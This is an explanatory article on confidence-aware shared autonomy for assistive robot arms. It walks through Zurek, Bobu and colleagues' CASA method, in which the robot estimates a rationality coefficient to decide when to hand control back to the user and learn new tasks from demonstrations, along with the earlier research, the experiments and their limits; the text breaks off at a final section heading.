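# Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy: Andreea Bobu and colleagues on robots that hand back control

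## Shared control and robots that doubt their model of the human, 2013 to 2020

When a person steers a robot arm by remote control, software can help by guessing which destination on its list the person wants to reach and adding movements in that direction. If the person is heading for a spot that is not on the list, and a listed spot lies close to the path, the arm starts to pull towards the listed spot and the person has to fight it. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) proposed that the robot detect when nothing on its list explains what the person is doing, and give back control. The person can then demonstrate the new task a few times, and the robot learns it and adds it to the list.

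Matthew Zurek and Andreea Bobu were joint first authors of the paper, with Daniel Brown and Anca Dragan as co-authors. All four were then at the University of California, Berkeley. Their method, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), combines two lines of research. The older one, which Dragan had worked on at Carnegie Mellon University, is about how a robot should mix its own actions with a person's commands. The other dates from 2018 and is about how a robot can tell that its model of a person no longer fits.

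### Mixing a person's commands with a robot's

In shared autonomy, a robot infers a person's goal and combines the person's commands with its own actions to reach it. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, trace the history of such help to 1963, when Goertz wrote about remotely operated manipulators for radioactive material. Engineers have since tried many arrangements, including robots that finish a grasp by themselves once the hand is close enough to the object, and robots that keep a cylinder at the right angle while the user pushes it into a socket.

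Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, brought these arrangements under one description, which they called policy blending. At every moment the robot predicts what the user wants, works out the best next action for that purpose, and carries out a weighted average:

robot's motion = α × (person's command) + (1 − α) × (robot's action)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. In the 2021 paper it stands for the person's share of control, or control authority; the earlier papers used the same letter for the robot's share. At α = 1 the person teleoperates the robot directly, without assistance. The rule that sets α, called arbitration, can determine which way the arm moves. If a user commands 10 centimetres a second to the left, the robot's prediction calls for 10 to the right, and α is 0.3, the arm moves right at 4 centimetres a second.

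To make the prediction, the robot scores motions with a cost function, which gives a lower score to a motion that serves a purpose better. For reaching a spot, the cost can be the distance to the spot, added up along the way. *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes how to guess the user's goal from these costs. The robot adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing it at a given goal, then compares the total with the cost of the lowest-cost path to that goal from the start. If the total is much higher, the user probably has a different goal in mind. Zurek and colleagues extended this approach to intents, their word for any tasks the user may want done. They represent each intent by a cost function, so the robot's list can include both pouring from a cup, scored by a neural network, and reaching for a bottle.

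In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) tested what happens when a robot guesses the user's goal wrong. Eight students steered a two-armed robot named HERB to the farther of two objects. On half of the tasks the robot predicted the right object, and on the other half it headed for the nearer, wrong one. It helped either timidly, never taking over completely, or aggressively, taking over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those with a wrong prediction took 30 seconds longer than those with a right one. Aggressive help in the wrong direction did the most harm. Users liked aggressive help on hard tasks when the prediction was right, but some said they stopped trusting that mode after seeing the robot go wrong.

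Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. But in this experiment they measured confidence only by closeness to the predicted object, so it rises whenever the arm comes near an object the robot knows, whatever brought it there. The students could also correct a wrong prediction, because the object they wanted was one of the two that the robot could predict. If they kept pulling, they would eventually get closer to it and the prediction would change. Users can't correct the robot this way when their goal is missing from its list.

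### Which goal, or any goal at all

Nobody steers a robot arm perfectly, so the robot needs a model that allows for clumsiness. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose motions with a probability that falls exponentially as cost rises. Write ξ for a motion, θ for an intent and C(ξ; θ) for the cost of the motion under that intent. Then

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β C(ξ; θ)) / ∫ exp(−β C(ξ′; θ)) dξ′

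where the integral runs over all the motions ξ′ the person could have made and keeps the probabilities summing to one. The coefficient β sets how strictly behaviour follows cost. Take two motions with costs of 1 and 3. At β = 0 the model treats them as equally likely, as it does every other motion, which amounts to a person moving at random. At β = 1 the cheaper motion is about seven times as likely as the dearer one, and at β = 5 about 22,000 times. As β grows without limit, the model describes a person who always picks the best motion there is. Most earlier work on shared autonomy fixed β, typically at 1, and left it alone.

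With this model and Bayes' rule, the robot can turn a stretch of steering into a probability for each intent on its list. It computes how likely the steering is under each intent, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This division can hide the fact that the user's actual intent is missing from the list. Suppose the list has two goals, equally probable at the start, and the user's path has a likelihood of one in a million under the first and one in a hundred million under the second. Both goals explain the path very badly, but after the division the first has a probability of 99 per cent because its likelihood is a hundred times higher. Zurek and colleagues point out that any arbitration rule based on such probabilities can therefore give strong help towards the wrong goal.

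This situation is called misspecification, meaning that what the person wants is not among the possibilities the robot can represent. A robot that handles ordinary uncertainty well can still fail in this case. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explained that existing methods considered which hypothesis might be correct, but not whether any of them was. Giving the robot a longer list of hypotheses helps, but any list that designers write in advance will leave out something that some user wants.

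### A quadcopter and a coffee spill

The robot's model of the human already includes a number, β, that could show when the model is wrong. Studies of human decisions call β the "rationality coefficient" and treat it as a trait of the person, with low values for people who seem to act at random. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead uses β to describe how well the robot's model fits the person's behavior. Someone who swerves around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the swerve looks irrational under the robot's model if the spill isn't on its map. The low β that fits the swerve is then a sign that the map is missing something. The paper renames the coefficient "model confidence" and has the robot estimate it in real time.

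Their example was a small quadcopter crossing a room where a person is walking. The robot models the walker as taking the most direct route to a known place. At each time step, it uses the walker's latest movement to update its probabilities for about ten values of β, spread over a logarithmic scale. Steps straight towards the goal make the high values more probable, and detours make the low ones more probable. Between updates the probabilities drift back towards even, so old steps gradually lose their influence, because a person can be predictable in one part of the room and not in the next. If the walker's destination is also uncertain, the robot can estimate it together with β.

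The estimate changes how the quadcopter flies. The walker's predicted positions form a narrow band leading to the goal when β is high and spread out in all directions when it is low. The planner rejects any point on a flight path where the chance of collision exceeds 1 per cent, so a wider spread makes the quadcopter leave the walker more room.

To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the estimated β with two fixed settings, one for high confidence (β = 10) and one for low confidence (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the quadcopter with the estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than both fixed versions, which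 came closer to the walker. In the last set of walks, people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which the robot did not have as a goal. All three versions kept similar distances, and the estimated β saved several seconds.

These comparisons are box plots of 16 recorded walks in each setting, so the walkers could not react to the drone. The model also assumed that people would ignore the robot. That assumption is perhaps tolerable for a quadcopter in a large room, but on a shared robot arm the person and the robot are moving the same machine.

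### Pushes that a robot should not learn from

Bobu applied the idea to that case in the 2018 paper with Andrea Bajcsy, Jaime Fisac and Anca Dragan. The four and Sampada Deglurkar then extended it in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). In both papers, a robot arm learns from people how to carry a cup. People teach it by guiding it through the whole motion (a demonstration) or by pushing it while it works (a correction).

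The robot's cost function is a weighted sum of a few features, each a measurable aspect of the motion, such as the distance to the table, the closeness to a laptop or the efficiency of the movement. The robot learns the weights, which θ now stands for. A robot that has to stay clear of the laptop should learn to put nearly all the weight on the laptop feature. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights is right.

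The robot in principle estimates θ and β jointly, keeping a probability for every pair. At β = 0 every motion is equally likely whatever the weights are, so a motion that only a β near 0 can explain leaves the robot's estimate of the weights unchanged. The robot therefore needs no separate instruction to disregard motions it cannot explain. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues scaled every set of weights to the same length to make values of β comparable.

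For demonstrations, they used a grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They replaced the integral in the formula with a sum over 1,500 sample motions, a shortcut they defend by saying it works in practice.

Corrections need an answer while the person's hand is still on the arm, and the joint calculation is too slow for that. Bobu and colleagues therefore split it in two. The robot first estimates β from how efficient the push was:

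β̂ = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Say the robot knows about the table but not about the person's body. The person shoves the arm sideways, away from herself, and it also sinks a little towards the table. A light push straight down would have brought it just as close to the table with far less effort. The difference in the formula is large, β̂ is small, and the shove was probably not about the table. In the second step the robot adjusts its weights:

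new weights = old weights − step size × w × (change in the features)

The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the probability, given β̂, that the known features explain the push. Earlier methods in effect always set w to 1, so the sideways shove would have taught the robot to stay close to the table.

To find out which values of β̂ go with pushes that the robot's features explain well or poorly, the researchers had 12 people each correct one aspect of the motion, then calculated β̂ with and without that aspect among the features. β̂ was significantly higher when the aspect was included (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it was left out.

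### What the 2020 tests found

Twelve people gave demonstrations, moving a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. In the first test they had to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot pooled all 12, it still settled on the right weights, but at a lower β. In the second test people had to keep the cup away from their own body, which no feature covered. The probability spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

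The result was less clear for closeness to the table, a feature the robot did have. According to the formula, the ideal motion drops to the table at once and skims along it. People lowered the arm gradually instead. One such demonstration gave no clear answer, but twelve together did. A low β can therefore also mean that the designers defined a known feature in a way that does not match how people move. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method cannot tell a missing hypothesis from a poor model of human behaviour.

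In the main test of corrections, which the 2018 paper had already reported, 12 new participants worked with a real robot arm. Ten of them had technical backgrounds. The robot either carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it lacked the feature that the person was trying to correct. Each participant worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that learned in full from every push. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the motion the robot ended up making and those of the motion it should have made. Estimating β lowered regret significantly when the robot's features explained the corrections poorly (p = 0.001) and made no detectable difference when they explained them well (p = 0.9991). With 12 people, the second result doesn't prove that the two methods are equal, but it gives no sign that estimating β made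 regret worse.

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). For example, they less often had to undo their own corrections. They did not report a significant gain in how well the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) or in whether it understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). This is about what one would expect, because disregarding a push protects what the robot already has right but does not fix what the person was trying to correct, such as the cup's angle.

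### When the wrong feature fits

The method also failed in one of the team's own demonstration tests. The task was again to keep the cup away from the person's body, a goal the robot could not represent. The arm started and ended where it had before, but the person started in a different position. Some people moved the cup along a route that happened to stay well clear of the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were teaching it about the laptop. Other people took the shortest route around their own body and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was correctly low. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence again, though its estimate leaned slightly towards the laptop.

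β measures whether some known objective fits the person's behaviour, and a wrong objective can fit. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. They expect it to get worse as robots become able to represent more hypotheses, because any single motion will more often fit one of them. Their remedy is to collect more, and more varied, input until no wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. That is reasonable to ask of someone teaching a robot, but a person halfway through steering an arm across a table has supplied only part of one motion. If that part happens to resemble a reach for a known goal, a robot that relies on β will help with that reach.

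## How the 2021 method estimates confidence and divides control

With CASA, the user steers the robot arm by pressing keys or moving a joystick, and a fixed mapping turns each command into joint velocities. The robot stores the commands and the positions the arm has passed through, then uses this record to compute how well each intent on its list explains the user's steering. The simulated arm in Zurek and colleagues' experiments repeated this calculation twice a second.

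### Measuring the detour

The calculation uses the comparison with which Dragan and Srinivasa had guessed users' goals. Zurek and colleagues call the result "suboptimality"; excess cost, or E, is a plainer name:

E = cost so far + cost of the cheapest completion − cost of the cheapest whole motion

For example, the intent might be to reach a bottle five steps from the arm, with a cost that adds up the remaining distance after each step. Going straight there costs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10. A user who has taken two straight steps has accumulated 4 + 3 and can finish with 2 + 1 + 0, so E is zero. A user who first backs away by one step adds 6, and then at least 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15, for a total of 21, so E is 21 − 10 = 11. This measure is generous because it assumes that the user will make no more mistakes.

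The optimal completion changes whenever the arm moves, so the robot plans a new one for each intent at every update, using a standard trajectory optimiser called TrajOpt. The computation grows in proportion to the number of intents, but the plans are independent, so a computer can work on them in parallel.

### Why the exact probability is out of reach

To get from E to a value of β, the robot needs the probability of the user's path under each intent. The noisily rational model gives probabilities to whole motions, and the user has made only part of one. The robot would have to take into account every way the user might go on:

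P(path so far | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost so far) × ∫ exp(−β × cost of completion) / ∫ exp(−β × cost of whole motion)

The upper integral runs over all completions and the lower one over all whole motions. A computer can calculate these for a pedestrian crossing a floor, but Dragan and Srinivasa noted that the calculation becomes intractable for robot arms. An arm with seven joints, each limited to ten speeds, would have ten million possible actions at each step and 10⁷⁰ possible motions of ten steps.

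Laplace's method replaces each integral with a formula. The quantity exp(−βC) is largest for the cheapest motion and falls off around it, so most of the integral comes from motions close to that one. Near its lowest point a smooth cost function is shaped roughly like a bowl. If a quadratic bowl with the same depth and curvature takes its place, the integral over n dimensions has a known value:

∫ exp(−βC) ≈ exp(−β × lowest cost) × (2π/β)^(n/2) / √|H|

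H is the Hessian, the matrix of the cost's second derivatives at the lowest point, and its determinant |H| measures how steeply the bowl rises. When the bowl is steep, few motions are nearly as good as the best one, so the integral is small.

If the arm has k dimensions of action and the task lasts T steps, a whole motion has Tk dimensions. After t steps, a completion has (T − t)k. Dividing one formula by the other leaves

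P(path so far | θ, β) ≈ exp(−βE) × (β/2π)^(tk/2) × √(|H of whole motion| / |H of completion|)

The robot now needs only two optimal motions and the curvature around them. Laplace's method is exact for a quadratic cost, such as the sum of squared velocities that Dragan and Srinivasa had found to work well. The summed distance to a goal is not quadratic, and a neural network's cost may not be either, so the approximation may be better for some intents than for others. The result also depends on the optimiser, because if TrajOpt settles on a poor whole motion, E comes out too small and the user's steering looks better than it was.

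### Solving for β

The robot then looks for the β that makes the observed steering most probable. After taking logarithms and dropping everything that does not contain β, it has to maximise

−βE + (tk/2) ln β

A higher β lowers the first term, because a strict model makes any detour less probable. It raises the second, because a strict model also concentrates its probability on fewer motions. The derivative, −E + tk/(2β), is zero at

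β̂ = tk / (2E)

This has the same form as the 2020 estimator for pushes, with excess cost in place of wasted effort and t steps in place of a single push. It equals k/2 divided by the average excess cost per step. On an arm with seven dimensions of action, β̂ equals 1 when the user's excess cost averages 3.5 units per step. Zurek and colleagues point out that the average is the right measure because even a competent user makes more small errors in a longer task.

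However, CASA's estimator counts all steps since the start equally, whereas the quadcopter of Fisac and colleagues let old steps lose influence. Suppose a user has an excess cost of 70 after ten steps, then changes her mind and steers perfectly towards the bottle. E stays at 70 while t grows, so β̂ takes ten more steps to climb from 0.5 to 1.

The formula also gives an infinite β̂ to someone whose first step happens to be perfect. Zurek and colleagues chose to add an exponential prior, which treats high values of β as less probable before the user has done anything. It changes the estimate to

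β̂ = tk / (2(λ + E))

where λ sets the strength of the prior. The estimate now cannot exceed tk/(2λ), so even a perfect user has to steer for more than 2λ/k steps before β̂ passes 1. As the task goes on and tk grows, the prior matters less.

Each intent now has its own β̂, and the robot picks the intent that makes the steering most probable given that β̂. Without the prior, the formula for β̂ makes β̂E equal tk/2 for every intent, so the factor exp(−β̂E) is the same for all of them. The intents then differ only in (β̂/2π)^(tk/2) times the curvature factor. If we ignore curvature, the most likely intent is the one with the highest β̂. Adding the prior doesn't change this ranking, because with the prior, exp(−β̂E) also rises with β̂.

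### Three ways to set the user's share

CASA sets the person's share of control directly from the β̂ of the chosen intent:

α = min(1, 1/β̂)

The person has full control when β̂ is 1 or less, half when it is 2, and a fifth when it is 5. The robot has the rest, and it contributes the first action of the optimal motion for the chosen intent. The person always keeps some influence because α never reaches zero.

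The formulas do not correct for a feedback loop. The robot calculates cost from the positions the arm has reached, and once it starts to help, it partly determines those positions. Its help makes the path look more like a good path to the chosen goal, which raises β̂ and lowers α further. The loop cannot start the assistance, because the user alone moves the arm while β̂ is at most 1, but it could make the assistance harder to override if the user changes course later.

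Earlier systems often used distance instead. In the form that Zurek and colleagues compared with CASA, which goes back to the HERB experiment of Dragan and Srinivasa, the rule is

α = min(1, d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which the robot does not help. If D is 20 centimetres and the arm is 5 centimetres from a known goal, the user has a quarter of the control, even if she is only passing by. The rule also needs an intent that has a location, which makes it a poor fit for a skill such as pouring.

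*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), a later study that CASA co-author Daniel Brown also worked on, shows how badly a similar rule can go wrong on a real robot arm. In the study, 18 people steered the arm with a joystick. One of the assistance methods computed confidence from closeness to an object (weight 0.7) and from how well the user's current command pointed towards it (weight 0.3). In one task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and only those two were on the robot's list of possible targets. The robot always had high confidence in a wrong object, and people did significantly worse than with no help. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when they steered unaided. Belsare and colleagues attribute the users' eventual success to a cap of 0.8 on the robot's share of control, which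 left users enough control to counteract its movements. The study did not include CASA, so it is evidence of the problem but does not show whether CASA solves it.

The other common approach is to use the robot's belief, meaning the probability P of the most likely of the n known intents. Written as the person's share, the version that Zurek and colleagues examined is

α = n(1 − P) / (n − 1)

The user has full control when all intents are equally probable and none when one of them is certain, though the paper states the rule in terms of the robot's share. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the belief in a wrong intent stays low only if the steering is about equally improbable under all the known intents. When Zurek and colleagues applied the rules to a computed path that led straight to an unknown goal, the belief in one known goal quickly went to 1, which would have left the user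 with no control. They therefore used the distance rule as the baseline for CASA.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. An arm with k = 7 knows two intents, and the user has steered for t = 10 steps. There is no prior, and the curvature factors are equal. The user's path has an excess cost of 70 under one intent and 80 under the other. Since tk is 70, the estimates are

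β̂ = 70/140 = 0.5 and β̂ = 70/160 ≈ 0.44

Both are below 1, so α is 1 and the robot stays out of the way.

With β fixed at 1, as in the earlier methods, the path is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under the better intent. The robot's belief in that intent is 99.995 per cent, and the belief-based rule leaves the user less than 0.01 per cent of the control. This calculation depends only on the gap of 10 between the two excess costs, so excess costs of 700 and 710 would produce the same belief, although the user would be ten times further from doing anything the robot knows. In that case, β̂ would fall to 0.05.

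CASA leaves the user in control because α depends on β̂, which measures how good the fit is. The belief only compares one fit with another, so the better intent still has a probability of about 99 per cent even if each intent gets its own β̂.

Now suppose the path has an excess cost of 7 under the better intent. Then β̂ is 5 and α is 0.2, so the robot supplies four fifths of the motion.

### The units of a cost function

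If a designer measured distance in millimetres instead of centimetres, the cost function in that last case would be ten times larger. The best motion and the ranking of all the others would stay the same. But the excess cost would rise to 70, β̂ would drop from 5 to 0.5, and the robot would stop helping a user who was doing exactly what it expected.

This effect need not change which intent the robot chooses. Multiplying the cost by ten also multiplies its second derivatives by ten, so the curvature factor in the likelihood exactly offsets the lower β̂. If the robot leaves this factor out and picks the intent with the highest β̂, the choice can depend on the units. Nothing offsets the effect on α in either case.

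Bobu and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2020 by scaling all sets of weights to the same length. They could do this because every hypothesis in their robot was a weighting of the same few features. CASA's list can include both a sum of distances and a neural network, which have no common weights to scale. Zurek and colleagues describe no normalisation for either hand-written or learned costs. The meaning of the value of 1 at which their robot begins to help therefore depends on the units of each cost function, and anyone who adds a new cost function would have to check that its β̂ values are comparable with the rest.

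### Learning what was missing

A low β̂ for the best intent is enough to make the robot assist less. In CASA, if β̂ is below a threshold ε for every known intent, the robot concludes that the user's intent is missing from its list and asks for demonstrations.

In the first few steps of a task, the prior keeps all the estimates low, whatever the user does, so a robot that ran this test too early would ask for a lesson at the start of every task. Clumsiness can also set off the test because, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, an extremely noisy user reaching for a known goal might appear to be doing something new.

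The user gives the demonstrations by direct teleoperation, with no help from the robot. Handing back control in this way avoids a problem that Dragan and Srinivasa warned about in 2012. Strong assistance towards a wrong goal spoils the data a robot might learn from, because the recorded path then includes the user's struggle against the robot.

To turn the demonstrations into a new intent, the robot uses deep maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means recovering a cost function from examples of behaviour. Here the cost function is a neural network C with adjustable parameters φ, and "maximum entropy" refers to the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1. Training adjusts φ step by step to reduce a loss L, whose gradient is approximately

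∇L ≈ average of ∇C over the demonstrations − average of ∇C over the network's own motions

TrajOpt finds the network's own motions by searching for those with nearly the lowest cost under the current version of C. Following the gradient downhill lowers the cost of the demonstrated motions and raises the cost of these other motions. TrajOpt then finds new low-cost motions under the updated C, and the process repeats. If the network at first gives a low cost to carrying a cup level all the way, but the people demonstrating tip it over a bowl, training raises the cost of the level motion and lowers the cost of tipping. The two averages cancel once the network's lowest-cost motions resemble the demonstrations in every respect that the parameters can affect.

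Because the learning method assumes β = 1, an ideal fit would scale the new cost so that steering as noisy as the demonstrations gives a β̂ of about 1. The robot only starts to help at that value, so a user would have to steer less noisily than in the demonstrations to get much help. But the actual procedure compares the demonstrations only with nearly optimal motions, not with the full spread that the model implies, so the scale may well come out differently.

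The robot adds the finished network to its list of intents. The next time the user wants to pour, the robot computes an excess cost and a β̂ for pouring, just as it does for the bottle. Zurek and colleagues chose cost functions as the common format for this reason, but suggest the idea could work with other kinds of learned skill. If an intent were a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, the robot could base its confidence on how probable the user's actions were under that policy.

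### Ignoring a push and yielding to a command

When CASA cannot explain a command, β is low and the robot carries out the command instead of its own plan. The robot in the 2020 corrections experiments did the opposite, giving little weight to a push it could not explain and carrying on with its own plan.

This is because the person's input serves a different purpose in each setting. In 2020 the robot was carrying the cup by itself, and a push was evidence about how it should carry the cup from then on. Learning the wrong objective from a push would have affected the rest of the motion, while ignoring the push left the robot with the objective it already had. In shared autonomy, the person is doing the task and the robot's action is optional. Discounting a joystick command would take control of the arm away from someone who may have no other way to move it. If CASA wrongly withholds help,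 the user is left with ordinary teleoperation.

Bobu and colleagues had allowed for such differences in the 2020 paper. They suggested that a robot carrying out a task near a person could ignore corrections it cannot explain, while one sharing a task with a person, such as moving an object together, might stop and ask what the person means. CASA does ask, by requesting demonstrations, but the arm will follow the user's commands even if she has not given any.

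## What the 2021 experiments showed

Because of the pandemic, Zurek and colleagues could not run their study in person with a physical robot, so they rebuilt their laboratory set-up in a simulator. Users controlled a JACO, an assistive arm with seven joints, with a keyboard. Six keys moved the arm's hand along three axes and two keys turned it.

At the start, the robot knew two goals, a green spot and a purple one. The first task was to reach the green spot. The second was to reach a red spot the robot did not know, and the third was to pour from a cup at a place it did not know. The intended route passed close to the green spot in both the second and third tasks.

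### Expert runs

The researchers first ran the three tasks with expert input. As the expert steered towards the green spot, β̂ for that goal rose, β̂ for the purple spot stayed low, and the user's share of control gradually shrank. Policy blending, which here set control by distance to the predicted goal, behaved similarly. Both methods brought the arm smoothly to the right place.

On the unknown tasks, policy blending wrongly inferred that the green spot was the expert's goal and pulled the arm towards it, so the expert had to steer against the robot. Under CASA, β̂ was slightly higher for the green spot than for the purple one, because the green spot was closer to the expert's route. But neither value rose above 1, and the expert kept full control. Once the robot had learned the two new intents from demonstrations, β̂ for the correct intent rose during the task and the robot began to help.

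The computed path that had quickly sent the robot's belief in a wrong goal to 1 produced a low β̂ for both known goals, so CASA would have left the user in full control. The path led to the red spot without any mistakes, so clumsiness can't explain the low β̂. This is the paper's clearest evidence that β̂ responds to a missing goal, though it comes from one path in one arrangement of goals.

### The user study

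Zurek and colleagues then recruited 11 people from the campus, 10 of them men, all aged 20 to 30 and most with a technical background. Each person worked with no assistance, with policy blending and with CASA, and the researchers balanced the order of the methods across people. After a practice task, participants did the task with the known goal and then the two unknown tasks. They then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task and repeated both tasks with CASA, which now had the learned cost functions.

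Participants saw an example of the right motion before each task. "Error" was the sum of squared differences between that motion and the one they produced, and "effort" was the number of keys they pressed. The researchers also calculated an efficiency cost, the sum of the arm's squared velocities.

On the known goal, CASA beat no assistance on effort (p < .0001) and error (p = .0013). The researchers compared it with policy blending using a non-inferiority test, which checks that one method is not worse than another by more than a given margin. CASA passed with margins of 0.065 for effort, 0.025 for efficiency cost and 0.26 for error. Such a test is most convincing when researchers fix the margin before they see the data, and Zurek and colleagues do not say whether they did. The margins also differ between tasks. For error, they are 1.4 on the unknown goal and 4.5 on pouring, where the comparison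 was with no assistance. The safest reading is that the margins limit how much worse CASA could plausibly have been.

On the unknown tasks before learning, CASA led to less effort (p = .0005) and less error (p = .005) than policy blending. Its results were about the same as with no assistance, as they should be if the robot leaves control to the user.

The methods did not differ overall in efficiency cost. CASA did better than policy blending on the unknown goal (p = .0032), but policy blending had the lowest cost of all on pouring. The researchers offer an explanation they call anecdotal: policy blending forced users to the wrong place and kept them from pouring. A robot that takes most of the control also evens out the user's unsteady commands, so the arm moved smoothly even though it went to the wrong place. A low efficiency cost is therefore a good result only if the user also completes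 the task.

Once CASA had learned the two unknown tasks, users put in less effort with it than without assistance. It did not improve error or efficiency on the unknown goal, perhaps because people can easily reach a spot unaided. Zurek and colleagues report that CASA outperformed no assistance on pouring, and they give test results for effort (p < .0001) and efficiency cost (p = .0054). They give none for error, which they had also predicted would fall.

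Some of this gain may come from practice. By the final phase, participants had done each unknown task with all three methods and demonstrated it five times. The researchers don't mention repeating the unassisted runs. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, since CASA also cut effort sharply on the known goal, where the order of methods was balanced.

In the survey, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the robot understood how they wanted the task done, whether it made the interaction easier and whether its assistance was useful. On the known goal, policy blending and CASA both scored well, and the no-assistance condition scored poorly. On the unknown tasks, every condition scored poorly except CASA after learning. The researchers report no significance tests for these ratings.

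Participants gave CASA little credit for handing back control, even though it reduced key presses and errors compared with policy blending. None of the questions covered whether they felt in control or had to fight the robot. A robot gives no useful assistance while it leaves control to the person, and participants rated it on that basis.

### What the study leaves untested

CASA is supposed to detect on its own that an intent is missing. In the user study, however, the researchers asked for demonstrations at a fixed point, regardless of β̂. They don't report how often the robot would have asked for a lesson on a task it already knew (a false alarm) or failed to detect a new task. Without these rates, readers can't judge how well the threshold ε works or how to set it.

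The layout also favoured CASA, because both unknown routes passed near a known goal. If the red spot had been far from the others, the older distance rule would also have left the user in control. The experiment shows how harmful that rule can be in a bad case, but not how often such cases arise in a kitchen.

The paper has "lifelong" in its title, but the robot learned only two new intents in these experiments. That is too few to show how often a wrong intent would happen to fit once the robot has many to choose from. The retest also used the same two tasks, so it doesn't show whether the robot could help someone pour somewhere else.

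Users may also adapt to bad help if they have time. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had people in a public space steer a robot to a cup while its assistance pulled towards wrong goals. People could still reach the cup. In a separate computer game with 24 players, participants described changing their strategy as the level of assistance changed, and the recorded key presses confirmed this. The harm that Zurek and colleagues measured might therefore shrink with experience. But these results also count against an assumption that CASA shares with most such systems, that people steer the same way whether or not the robot is helping.

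Even a robot that has identified the right intent can help too much. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, tested 12 people on picking up and stacking objects with a real robot arm. Half of the trials involved conditions outside the robot's training. When the robot's share of control depended on its confidence in the user's intent, and not on its own ability, people succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, compared with 83 per cent when they steered unaided. Success rose to 92 per cent when the robot also held back whenever its own predicted movements were inconsistent. The study measured intent confidence as a probability over a fixed list, not as β. But β̂ also takes no account of how well the robot can carry out the intent, so a robot that had learned pouring poorly could have a high β̂ and still spill.

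### Clumsy or new?

CASA's main weakness, which Zurek and colleagues concede, is that it can mistake very clumsy steering for a new task. Their estimates did tolerate some imprecise steering.

This happens because the formula for β̂ reduces everything the user has done to a single total of excess cost. Suppose two people drive a seven-jointed arm and each averages 7 units of excess cost per step. One is moving steadily towards a new spot, and the other wants to reach the green spot but has a tremor. Leaving the prior aside, β̂ is 0.5 for both, and the robot helps neither. Their paths differ, because a tremor moves the arm back and forth across the route while someone with a new goal moves it away in one direction, but the total does not preserve that difference.

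This is the right response for the first person. The second person needs help because she steers badly, but her bad steering also leads the robot to withhold it. If β̂ falls below the threshold, the robot will also ask her to demonstrate, without assistance, a task it already knows.

This matters because the JACO is an assistive arm, and many of its potential users have motor impairments. The 2021 study included no such users. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall explain in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) that the command a robot receives can differ from the one the person intended, because of the impairment or the device. One common device is a sip-and-puff switch, a straw that the user breathes into. Soft breaths move the robot and hard ones change which direction of movement the straw controls, so a user who breathes slightly too hard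 switches direction instead of moving the robot. Fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw make such errors more likely.

CASA could rate even flawless use of a straw as poor, because the arm moves along one dimension at a time and stands still while the user switches to another. In the earlier example of a bottle five steps away, standing still for one step adds 5 units of excess cost. The participants in 2021 never had to switch because they had a key for every direction.

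People with similar injuries can also differ widely. Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall (2024), in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, had two people with cervical spinal cord injuries fetch a cup with a real JACO and a sip-and-puff switch. Without assistance, one took 119 and 167 seconds on her two attempts. The other took 455 and 528 seconds, switched modes about three times as often, and succeeded only once. A fixed β̂ threshold for starting assistance is unlikely to suit both.

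An earlier comparison by Nejati Javaremi and Argall, *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), had more mixed results. Eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without operated a robot arm through three kinds of device. Most measures of their commands, such as smoothness, depended on the device and not on the injury. The smoothness of the arm's path depended on both, and CASA calculates its costs from the path. The groups also differed in average age (45 and 27) and in the proportion of women, so injury may not explain the whole difference. Still, Nejati Javaremi and Argall concluded that data from uninjured people are a poor basis for designing assistance that adapts to its user.

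### Measuring a person's β in advance

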